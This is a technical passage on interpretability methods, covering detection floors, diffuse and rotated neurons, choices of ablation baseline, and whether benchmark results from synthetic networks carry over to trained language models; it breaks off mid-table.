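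SynthSAEBench shows a related gap on a larger scale. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more, MCC rose for every type of autoencoder while F1 fell. Strong examples made the directions easier to learn, but weak ones became harder to distinguish from overlap with other features. A test that compared only directions would have shown an improvement, even though the latents had become worse at indicating when their features were present.

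## Recovering diffuse neurons

Diffuse neurons are the hardest to recover because none of their scores is large. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.01 to an output when a text is in French, and each makes similarly small contributions for many other features. If a researcher sets the neurons to zero one at a time, in an experiment that can't detect changes below 0.02, every neuron appears to do nothing. But setting all 100 to zero together lowers the output on French text by 1.

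A monosemantic neuron can also have a small effect if its outgoing weight is tiny, so a small effect alone doesn't show that a neuron is diffuse. To identify a diffuse neuron, the researcher has to measure many small influences, each close to the limit of what the experiment can detect.

### How small an effect a test can detect

The 0.02 limit in this example is a detection floor. Part of a floor usually comes from variation between inputs, which more data can average out. Another part comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic and may remain however much data is used.

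To deal with the variation, the researcher runs each input twice, once with the neuron intact and once with it ablated, and records the difference in the output. The number of inputs needed is:

n = (2.8 × noise / effect)²

The noise is the standard deviation of the differences. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses this formula to compare two language models on the same questions, but it works equally well for comparing one network with and without a neuron.

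For an effect of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, n is 28², or 784 inputs. With 196 inputs, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect is 0.02, as in the example.

Running the same inputs with and without the neuron greatly reduces the number of inputs needed. Suppose the output has a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, and its values with and without the neuron have a correlation of 0.995. The differences between the paired values then have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the researcher needs 784 inputs. With separate inputs for the two conditions, the researcher would need 156,800 for each.

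Testing many neurons requires still more runs per neuron, because some neurons would otherwise pass by chance. The usual correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 100 neurons, this raises n, the number of ablated runs per neuron, from 784 to about 1,870. For a model with 250,880 MLP neurons, n would be about 3,650, for a total of more than 900 million ablated runs.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, recommends calculating the smallest detectable effect before running an experiment, because sometimes no feasible sample is large enough. The paper also warns against treating effects just above and just below that threshold as different in kind. In an early experiment on how a language model refuses requests, one intervention had a detectable effect and another did not, so they seemed different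 in kind. A larger experiment that compared the two effects directly found only a difference of degree.

Positive controls, which are cases with a known effect, can show the smallest effect the procedure can detect. In a synthetic network, the designer can plant neurons with effects of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and see which ones the procedure finds.

### Diffuse or unused

A neuron whose scores are all small or all similar may be diffuse. It may also be unused, so that its activation never depends on the features, or it may belong to a group of neurons that represents clean features in directions that don't line up with single neurons.

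Noise can make an unused neuron look diffuse. Suppose there are 500 features, and a diffuse neuron depends on 100 of them, with an influence of 0.01 each, while an unused neuron depends on none. If every measured score has random noise of about 0.02, the effective number of features comes out at about 166 for the diffuse neuron and about 167 for the unused one, whose scores are pure noise.

Switching on all 500 features together makes it easy to tell a diffuse neuron from an unused one. The diffuse neuron's activation rises by 1, while the unused neuron's stays the same. This works if the influences have the same sign, since positive and negative ones would cancel.

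### Clean features in rotated directions

Suppose four linear units, which are neurons without a ReLU, read four features:

u₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄

u₂ = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5x₄

u₃ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 0.5x₄

u₄ = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄

Every influence is 0.5 in size, so each unit has an effective number of 1² / 0.25 = 4, the highest possible with four features. But the layer is only a rotated version of four separate features. Adding the units and halving the result gives the first one back:

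0.5(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄) = x₁

The same sum with different signs gives x₂, x₃ or x₄. Each of these new directions has an effective number of 1.

Now suppose all four units compute 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄). Their influences have the same sizes as before, but the same rotation produces x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ in one direction and zero in the other three. These units really are diffuse, because the layer contains only the sum of the features and no rotation can separate them. The two layers differ only in the signs of the influences, so a researcher who records only sizes cannot tell them apart.

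A researcher who does not know the right rotation can search for it. Quartimax, a method from 1953 that appears in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020), looks for the rotation with the largest sum of fourth powers. Rotation does not change the sum of squares, so a larger sum of fourth powers generally means fewer features per direction. In the first layer above, the sum of fourth powers rises from 1 to 4.

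Rotation can also hide a clean feature below the detection floor of 0.02. With 1,024 features and 1,024 units in a similar arrangement, every weight would have magnitude 1/32, and removing one unit would change a feature's recovered value by only about 0.001.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a small example by hand. Their network computes a logical AND using two hidden units whose weights they had rotated by 20 degrees:

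h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, and it is correct on all four inputs. Each unit has an effective number of 1.26, so a rule with a limit of 1.5 would call both monosemantic. But suppose a researcher copies h₁ from a run on (true, true) into a run on (false, true). If h₁ stood for x₁, the answer would become "true", but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the researcher first rotates the two units back by 20 degrees, every swap gives the right answer.

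Geiger and colleagues then used gradient descent to find such rotations in trained networks, a method they call distributed alignment search. One network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched within both pairs or within neither. When the researchers swapped groups of whole neurons in the first layer, the network agreed with the intended program in at most 73% of cases. When they applied a learned rotation before swapping, agreement reached 100%.

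A flexible search can also find structure by chance. In networks with random weights, the method achieved higher agreement once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A rotation found in a large layer should therefore be compared with results from random copies of the network.

Rotating back is exact only if no ReLU comes in between. If each of the four units had a ReLU, x₂ alone would produce activations of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, and rotating back would give 0.5 for both x₁ and x₂. This is some reason to expect features to align with a network's MLP neurons.

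The evidence from language models is mixed. On *MIB*, learned rotations were the best way to locate a program's variables in a model's hidden vectors, which suggests that many variables do not line up with single neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons gave circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, so we can't assume that features are always rotated.

A designer can add the rotated case to a test without changing what the network computes. *Network Dissection* (2017) rotated a layer of an image classifier and undid the rotation in the next layer, so every output stayed the same. Doing this to a network with planted monosemantic neurons would give the neurons flat profiles, and the designer would know the rotation that recovers their original roles.

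### Ablating neurons in groups

Group ablation replaces the activations of several neurons in the same run. For the 100 neurons with effects of 0.01, the combined effect is 1. If the noise for each neuron is 0.1 and independent of the others, the combined noise is also 1, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of neurons. The formula then gives about 8 inputs instead of 784, though it is only approximate for samples this small. But if the neurons' effects all rise and fall together, the combined noise is 10 and the researcher still needs 784 inputs.

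Testing a group takes only one run per input, but there are far too many groups to test them all. One hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion groups of ten. Dividing the neurons into ten groups of ten takes far fewer runs. If the effect is evenly spread, every group has an effect of 0.1. If one neuron produces the whole effect, its group has an effect of 1 and the others have none. The average is 0.1 in both cases, so the researcher has to look at the differences between groups.

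Even then, the group result does not determine each member's role. An effect of 0.1 could come from ten neurons that contribute 0.01 each, or from six that contribute about 0.017 each and four that do nothing. Single ablation with a floor of 0.02 would miss the contributing neurons in both cases.

Testing every combination of neurons is possible for small groups. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons for each question and measured the effects of all 4,096 subsets. When a small language model had to pick the right capital from two options, a subset's effect was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

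The effects added up less closely on two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step, which often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". Across three models, subsets of neurons had on average about 80% of the effect predicted by adding up the neurons' individual effects. Rounding error was between 0.125 and 0.5 on the scale of the model's raw output scores, so smaller interactions could have gone unnoticed.

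Yavuz also found that the full group was rarely necessary. Replacing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer for 28 model-question pairs. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

### Redundancy and cancellation

Redundant neurons can look diffuse when a researcher removes them one at a time, as in the OR network, where neither neuron seems to matter. In a larger example, six neurons drive Llama-3.1-8B's choice of word after "an", but removing any one of them has little effect. Shilov and colleagues found that removing the strongest neuron and a second one raised the KL divergence to 0.65. Removing a third as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56.

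Keeping one neuron and removing the rest of its group distinguishes these neurons from diffuse ones. The strongest of the six can produce most of the effect alone, whereas keeping one of the 100 diffuse neurons would preserve only 1% of that group's effect.

Some groups of neurons cause severe damage only when all of them are masked. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified four neurons in each of two small Llama models. Masking up to three of them did mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to five or six orders of magnitude. Perplexity's exponential scale exaggerates large losses, but it does not explain this result. If the four neurons had contributed equally on a logarithmic scale, masking just one would have multiplied perplexity by roughly 18 to 32.

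Cancellation causes the opposite problem. Suppose 50 neurons each add 0.01 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.01. Ablating all 100 changes nothing, so the group appears unused. Ablating a random half of them typically changes the output by about 0.05, because the half rarely contains exactly 25 of each kind. This is above the floor of 0.02, so ablating several random halves would reveal the group.

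Ablating many neurons also disturbs the network a lot, and some of the damage may be unrelated to their roles. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) therefore tests how much of an ablation's effect would follow from any change of the same size at the same place. For a diffuse group, this comparison is more informative than ablating the same number of random neurons, which may disturb the network much less.

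### Importance scores for pruning reasoning models

Pruning shrinks a model by removing the parts that matter least, so it depends on scores for how much each part matters. The November 2026 study *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* measured how reliable such scores are in small reasoning models. For its neuron tests, it used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and recorded how ablating neurons changed the model's error in predicting its own reasoning on school mathematics problems.

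The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, well below the floor of about 0.0001 set by rounding errors. Rankings from two halves of the data agreed well only for large groups:

| Neurons in each group | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The study's conclusion that no method can measure single-neuron importance at this scale seems too strong. The models ran in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, so higher precision might make smaller effects measurable.

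The effects of ablating neurons individually also failed to predict the effects of ablating them in groups. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects summed to a negative number, which predicts that ablating the group would reduce the error. But ablating the group increased the error in 45 of the 50. The typical group effect was about a tenth the size of the sum.

The study attributes this to cancellation between neurons, but measurement error could produce the same pattern. If each neuron's effect is a difference from the same unablated run, any error in that run enters all 100 differences. An error of 0.00002, a fifth of the floor, would add up to 0.002. It is suspicious that all 50 sums have the same sign.

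Although the scores ranked individual neurons unreliably, they were still useful for choosing large sets. Ablating the top 1% of neurons raised the error by 0.70, compared with at most 0.085 for random sets.

These results come from one family of trained models, and nobody planted roles in their neurons. They show that the individual scores were unreliable, but not that the neurons were diffuse. Many of the neurons could be redundant or unused on these problems, and then their individual scores would be just as close to zero.

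## How the baseline and the type of intervention change the answer

The choice of ablation baseline can reverse a ranking of neurons, even in a network whose output is just the neuron's activation.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to the neuron's activation on another input from the reference set, and averages the effects over many draws.

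A neuron's activation on a given input is its average activation plus the deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads.

| Baseline | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | How would the output change if the neuron contributed nothing at all? |
| Mean | How much does the output depend on the neuron's deviation from its average? |
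| Resample | How would the output change if the neuron had its activation from another input? |

Suppose the output is y = h. One neuron has an activation of 5 on every input, while another is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. Their scores, as the average size of the change in y, are:

| Neuron | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Informative | 1 | 1 | 1 |

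The informative neuron's mean is 0, so zero and mean ablation are the same for it. Resampling leaves it unchanged half the time and changes it by 2 the other half, so the average change is also 1. Only this neuron carries any information about the input, but zero ablation ranks the constant neuron first. The constant neuron's score is correct, since the output would fall by 5 without it, but the score doesn't show that the neuron responds to anything.

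Scores from mean and resample ablation also depend on the reference set. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these methods delete only information that varies across that set. Suppose a neuron's activation h is 1 for French text and 0 for other text, and y = h again. On a French text, zero ablation gives an effect of 1. Mean ablation gives 0.5 if half of the reference texts are French, and 0 if all of them are.

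Mean and resample ablation can also disagree. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation uses the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many activations. Suppose the output is the absolute value of the informative neuron's activation, y = |h|, which a network can compute as ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h). Because h is always 1 or −1, the output is 1 on every input, and resampling never changes it. But mean ablation sets h to 0, a value the neuron never takes, and the output falls to 0.

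### Constant activations in language models

Language models have something like the constant neuron. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few values in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than a typical one and nearly the same on every input. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest has a mean of about 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, while the median size is about 0.2.

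Setting four of these values to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these values being large, but hardly at all on how they vary.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models and found that some depend less heavily on massive activations. Zeroing these activations raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 7.26 to 18,441 on one collection of texts, but raised that of Falcon-2-11B only from 4.91 to 5.28. Replacing them with the mean left both perplexities unchanged. Massive activations are values in the residual stream, not MLP neurons, but these results are still a good reason to include constant neurons in a synthetic test.

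Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation, and *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly more in image classifiers. One possible reason is that many ReLU neurons are inactive on most inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on 99% of inputs and 10 on the rest, so its mean is 0.1. Zero ablation changes the activation on only 1% of inputs, and the average change over all inputs is 0.1. Mean ablation changes it on every input, by about 0.2 on average.

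*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) includes a neuron's most common activation as a baseline, which suits both kinds of neuron. It would be 0 for the mostly inactive neuron and 5 for the constant one.

### Removing a neuron or inserting its activation

Researchers can also insert a neuron's activation into a run where it was absent. This tests whether the neuron is sufficient, while removing the activation tests whether it is necessary.

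In the OR network, removing one neuron when both are at 1 doesn't change the output, but setting one to 1 when both are at 0 raises the output to 1. Each neuron is therefore sufficient but not necessary for an output of 1. In the AND network, each is necessary but not sufficient.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that insertion and removal measure different quantities, and constructs cases where each insertion is sufficient on its own although no single removal matters. A disagreement between an insertion score and a removal score is therefore not evidence that either is wrong.

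### FlyHack: the same connections under different baselines

The baseline also affects attribution metrics, because they estimate the effect of an intervention. For the constant neuron with y = h, activation times gradient gives 5 if the baseline is zero and 0 if it is the mean. Each score exactly matches the effect of ablating the neuron to the same baseline, but a tester who compared the zero-baseline score with the effect of mean ablation would conclude that the metric had failed.

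*FlyHack*, which Aashish Dhawan released in October 2026, measured the effect of such a mismatch in flyvis, a trained network that estimates motion in films. Flyvis has 64 types of cell from the fly's visual system, connected according to a map of real fly connections. Training set the strength of each of the 604 connections between types.

Dhawan replaced each connection in turn in ten trained versions of the network, which gave a complete list of single-connection effects. The experiment covered two behaviours, the network's motion estimate for moving stripes and its estimate for stripes that swap light and dark at each step, which it detects as backward motion. The second estimate is a less reliable test because in six of the ten versions it was at most about 2% of the first.

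For mean replacement, Dhawan averaged each connection's signal over six other films, whose stripes moved in other directions, because an average from the film under test would have leaked information about it. Using these averages, a search found small sets of connections that seemed to reproduce the network's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. But 13 of those 16 sets contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output.

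The test compared two metrics, edge attribution patching and integrated gradients, with the measured effects.

| Metric | Baseline for the score | Baseline for the ablation | Rank correlation, first behaviour | Rank correlation, second behaviour | AUROC for the true top 20 | Share of the true top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 50% |
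| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 49% |
| Edge attribution patching | Mean | Mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 66% |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 44% |
| Integrated gradients | Mean | Mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 51% |

For mean replacement, edge attribution patching had an average rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects when the baselines matched, and 0.126 when the score used a baseline of zero instead. Integrated gradients did worse, even with matching baselines. This may be because its path changes all the connections together, while each ablation changes only one.

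The most important connections ranked highly despite the mismatch. A connection that carries a strong, changing signal to the output is likely to have a large effect under any baseline. The AUROC depends only on whether the top 20 rank above the other 584, whereas the rank correlation depends on the order of all 604.

Even among the 100 connections with the largest effects, the correlation was only 0.132 with mismatched baselines, compared with 0.783 with matching ones, so noise among negligible connections does not fully explain the low correlation. Mismatched baselines may lower the correlation partly because changing the baseline can reverse an effect's sign. If a connection carries a signal of 5 on average but currently carries 4, setting it to zero lowers the signal by 4, while setting it to its mean raises it by 1.

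Even with matching baselines, the metrics missed important connections. Edge attribution patching placed about 13 of the true top 20 connections in its own top 20. Across all ten networks and both behaviours, it ranked 72 of the 400 true top connections outside its top 40, and integrated gradients ranked 127 outside its own. Inhibitory connections, which suppress the cells they feed into, were no more common among the misses than among the important connections generally, although Dhawan had predicted that they would make up most of the misses.

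The true top 20 connections changed with the baseline. On average, only 6.6 connections for the first behaviour and 5.3 for the second were in the top 20 under all three methods: zero replacement, mean replacement and a method that used the signal from the other behaviour.

These results are for individual connections. A neuron usually has many connections, and ablating it removes all of its influence, not just the part carried by one of them. In the closest test to neuron ablation, Dhawan silenced whole cell types, and integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.936 for connections with zero baselines.

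The choice of baseline matters for language models as well as flies. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora and colleagues found that gradient methods that did well when the experiment replaced activations with those from another input did much worse when it replaced them with zeros.

### Neuron circuits under zero and mean ablation

The conclusions of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a May 2026 study of language models, hardly depended on the baseline. The study tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning the same parts matter in different examples of a task, and specific, meaning those parts matter less for other tasks.

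The researchers used five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest scores. A task's circuit was the set of neurons they selected in at least half of the examples.

These neuron circuits were inconsistent, typically covering only about 4% of the neurons selected for a single example, compared with 78 to 89% for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs. But they were much more specific to their tasks. Zeroing a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did. For heads and MLPs, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

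The researchers then repeated the ablations with means from altered versions of the examples. The table shows the averages for neuron circuits. Necessity is the accuracy lost from ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost from ablating random neurons, divided by the original accuracy.

| Method that selected the neurons | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
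|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Across all combinations of tasks and circuits, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.86 for integrated gradients and 0.80 for RelP. The largest differences were in two Llama models, where the necessity of the RelP circuits fell from 0.48 to 0.39 and from 0.49 to 0.36. The type of ablation could not affect the consistency result, which comes from comparing lists of neurons without ablating any.

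This is compatible with FlyHack because FlyHack compared scores with the effects of individual connections, while the language-model study kept the same neurons and compared the effects of ablating whole sets. A set as a whole can matter under both baselines even when the scores within it are badly wrong.

How the researchers chose the neurons probably helped too. Both methods multiply by the change in a neuron's activation between an example and an altered copy, so a constant neuron scores zero and stays out of the circuit. This removes the neurons on which zero and mean ablation disagree most.

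Different sets of connections can also do the same job. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying words from five language models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, even when the researchers repeated the search with words of the same frequency. But circuits from one frequency range also worked on words from the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by circuits from most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

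Even for whole sets, the type of intervention can matter a lot. Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's accuracy could look up to 85 percentage points higher if they kept every outgoing connection of its parts instead of only the selected ones. When Geng and colleagues tested altered versions of a known circuit, zero ablation often favoured the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well.

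### States that the network never visits

The main objection to ablation is that it can put a network into a state that no input produces. The network's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. In the example with y = |h|, the neuron looks important under mean ablation only because the ablation sets h to 0.

Using natural values for each neuron does not fully solve this problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Copying the first neuron's value from the first state into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle.

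An unnatural state can be harmless. A researcher could set a disconnected neuron to 1,000 without affecting anything else. But it can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with four neurons that feed into three others:

k₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

k₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

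The network outputs "A" if k₁ + k₂ + k₃ is above zero, and "B" otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). In all four states, k₃ is zero.

Suppose a researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Now k₁ and k₂ are zero, but k₃ is 0.5, so the network outputs "A". The intervention works as expected, but only because of k₃, which plays no part in the network's normal outputs. The redundant channels in Zhang and colleagues' colour counter cause a similar problem when an attribution method uses black pixels.

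Zero ablation is especially prone to side effects. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that zeroing an irrelevant part of a model can disturb later parts that matter. In its experiments, zero ablation required larger circuits than mean ablation to maintain good performance.

### Replies to the objection

Whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on the claim. Someone who plans to prune a neuron needs to know what happens without it, so zero ablation is the right test, however unusual the resulting state. *Thinking Sparks!* similarly treats a large effect from zero-ablating an attention head only as evidence that the model needs the head, not as a precise measure of what the head normally does.

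For claims about normal behaviour, researchers can measure how far an intervention moves the network and compare it with a control. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this when studying how the language model Gemma 3 states its confidence. Inserting activations at one position in the text restored 24.3% of the original confidence, but inserting them at the next position restored none. Both insertions moved the activations about equally far from their normal values, so general disruption cannot explain the difference.

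But a small distance does not rule out a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by planting pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest value it received on any test prompt, so it stayed inactive unless an intervention pushed its input over the threshold. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had relied on them.

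Liu and Chen then looked at interventions that had produced the expected answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of distance from natural states had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying the interventions that relied on a planted pathway, below the 0.5 expected by chance. These interventions therefore tended to be closer to natural states than those that used the normal mechanism. This is probably because a planted pathway can change the answer after a small push, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

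Their alternative is to restrict later neurons to their natural ranges and check whether the answer still holds. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00). But it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual (AUROC 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models).

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions were found to rely heavily on activity outside the natural range. The true share could be higher, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its range. Liu and Chen intervened on whole residual-stream vectors, so the 0.8% is also weak evidence about setting individual neurons to zero.

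Interventions found by optimisation need more caution, because a high success rate is weak evidence about the model's normal mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly from those pathways.

Another reply is to choose a baseline that minimizes unnecessary damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two sources of damage. Deletion removes information the network needs, while spoofing inserts misleading information. The paper's method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that keeps the ablated network's output closest to the original. For y = |h|, that constant is 1 or −1, so the effect is zero, as it is with resampling.

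One comparison of baselines used GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation caused only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. All four methods remove all information about the current input, so the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing. Most of the damage from zero ablation on this task therefore came from spoofing rather than the loss of useful information.

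Optimal ablation requires a separate search for each part's best constant, which would take a lot of compute for hundreds of thousands of neurons. It also does not guarantee a natural state, because the best constant can be a value the neuron never produces.

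## Whether results on synthetic models carry over to trained ones

Researchers want to use influence metrics on ordinary trained networks, but they can check a metric's results only on networks whose neuron roles they already know. How well a synthetic result carries over to trained networks depends on whether the metric passed or failed, and on why.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

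If developers claim that their metric finds the right role for every neuron in any ReLU network, a single error disproves the claim, whether the network's weights were trained or set by a designer. Getting every role right in one network proves very little, because the metric could fail on another.

The failure counts against the metric only if the ground truth uses the same quantity that the metric measures. Comparing single-ablation scores with Shapley values, for instance, would produce apparent errors in the OR network even if the metric measured the effect of ablation correctly. The OR network does show that a neuron with an ablation score of 0 can still have a role.

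Developers can also respond to a metric's failure on a compiled network by limiting their claim to trained language models. Few of them would say that a metric works on every network, and the failure does not strictly refute the narrower claim. It still counts against the metric if trained models share the cause of the failure, so the tester has to find the cause of each failure as well as count the failures.

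### Results that may not carry over

A metric can fail because of a structure that training rarely or never produces. Suppose a neuron's activation h is 1, and the output rises with it until it levels off at 1:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − kh)

If the weight k is 0.8, the output is 0.8. Activation times gradient also gives 0.8, which is the effect of ablating the neuron (setting it to zero). If k is 10, the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the score is 0 although the ablation effect is 1. The score equals the ablation effect for any k between 0 and 1, but is 0 for any k above 1.

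A designer who tried only k = 10, a typical weight in the networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote, would reject the metric. Trying a range of values would show the point where it starts to fail. Researchers could then check how often trained networks operate beyond that point by comparing the gradient's estimate with an actual ablation, which they can do in any network without knowing its neurons' roles.

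Passing a test on a synthetic model can be misleading when the planted roles are too clean. Comparing a neuron's average activation with and without each feature gives a perfect influence profile if the features are independent and the planted influences are large. But this method makes a monosemantic neuron look polysemantic when two features usually occur together, and it misses influences below its detection floor.

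### What a designer can vary

Synthetic and trained models differ in at least five ways that could affect a metric.

| Property | Synthetic models | Ordinary trained models | Can a designer vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 2.7 million parameters in TracrBench | Often billions of parameters | Partly. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 known features, but no network that uses them |
| Weight distribution | Sparse in compiled models, closer to natural in InterpBench | Nearly all weights non-zero and small | Yes, by rescaling weights or by training under constraints |
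| Mix of roles | Mostly monosemantic in compiled models | Disputed | Yes, by setting weights by hand |
| Feature correlation | Often none | Common | Yes, by changing the data |
| Backup behaviour | Little, unless the designer plants it | Present in some groups of neurons | Yes, but the natural form may differ |

In a controlled test, the designer changes one of these properties while holding the others fixed. Backup behaviour is a good example because a single number can control it. Take a feature x, a neuron a that copies it, and a backup neuron b:

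a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − 2a)

y = a + cb

When x is 1, a is 1 and b is 0, so the output is 1. Setting a to 0 raises b to 1 and changes the output to c, so the ablation effect of a is 1 − c. This effect is 1 with no backup (c = 0), 0.3 with partial backup (c = 0.7), and 0 with full backup (c = 1). Activation times gradient is 1 in all three cases, because a small change in a does not switch b on. The two metrics therefore agree when there is no backup and differ more as c increases. In the OR network, by contrast, neither metric reveals the redundancy.

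Controlled tests can't cover a property that nobody has thought of, so some researchers have started from an oddity in a trained model and built a toy model that reproduces it. A study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, did this for interference weights, the accidental connections that superposition creates. The toy model passes features through a narrow layer with weights W, so the virtual weights between features are WᵀW.

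In the toy model, a weight's effect on the model's error predicted whether the weight belonged to the circuit that training was meant to produce. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also found interference in a trained transformer, so the phenomenon carried over. But there was no list of the transformer's intended weights, so the researchers could not check their classification against one as they had in the toy model. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which findings from their toy models of superposition would generalise to real networks.

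### Comparing rankings in MIB

The most direct way to check whether a ranking of methods carries over from synthetic models to trained ones is to run the same methods on both. *MIB* does this for circuit discovery. Its synthetic model has a known circuit for the IOI task, which is to complete a sentence with the right name. Its trained models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Their tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions.

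Nobody has the full answer key for a trained model, so *MIB* measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the answer that would be right for an altered input. "Nothing" means the model with every component's activation replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, then f is 4/5 = 0.8. *MIB* calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and reports the circuit-model distance, which is the area between the curve of f and a line at 1. The best distance is 0. A second score, the area under the curve, is higher for methods that find the parts that help the model.

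The table shows the known-circuit results next to those for two trained models on the same task. EAP is edge attribution patching and IG is integrated gradients.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP with IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean baseline | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
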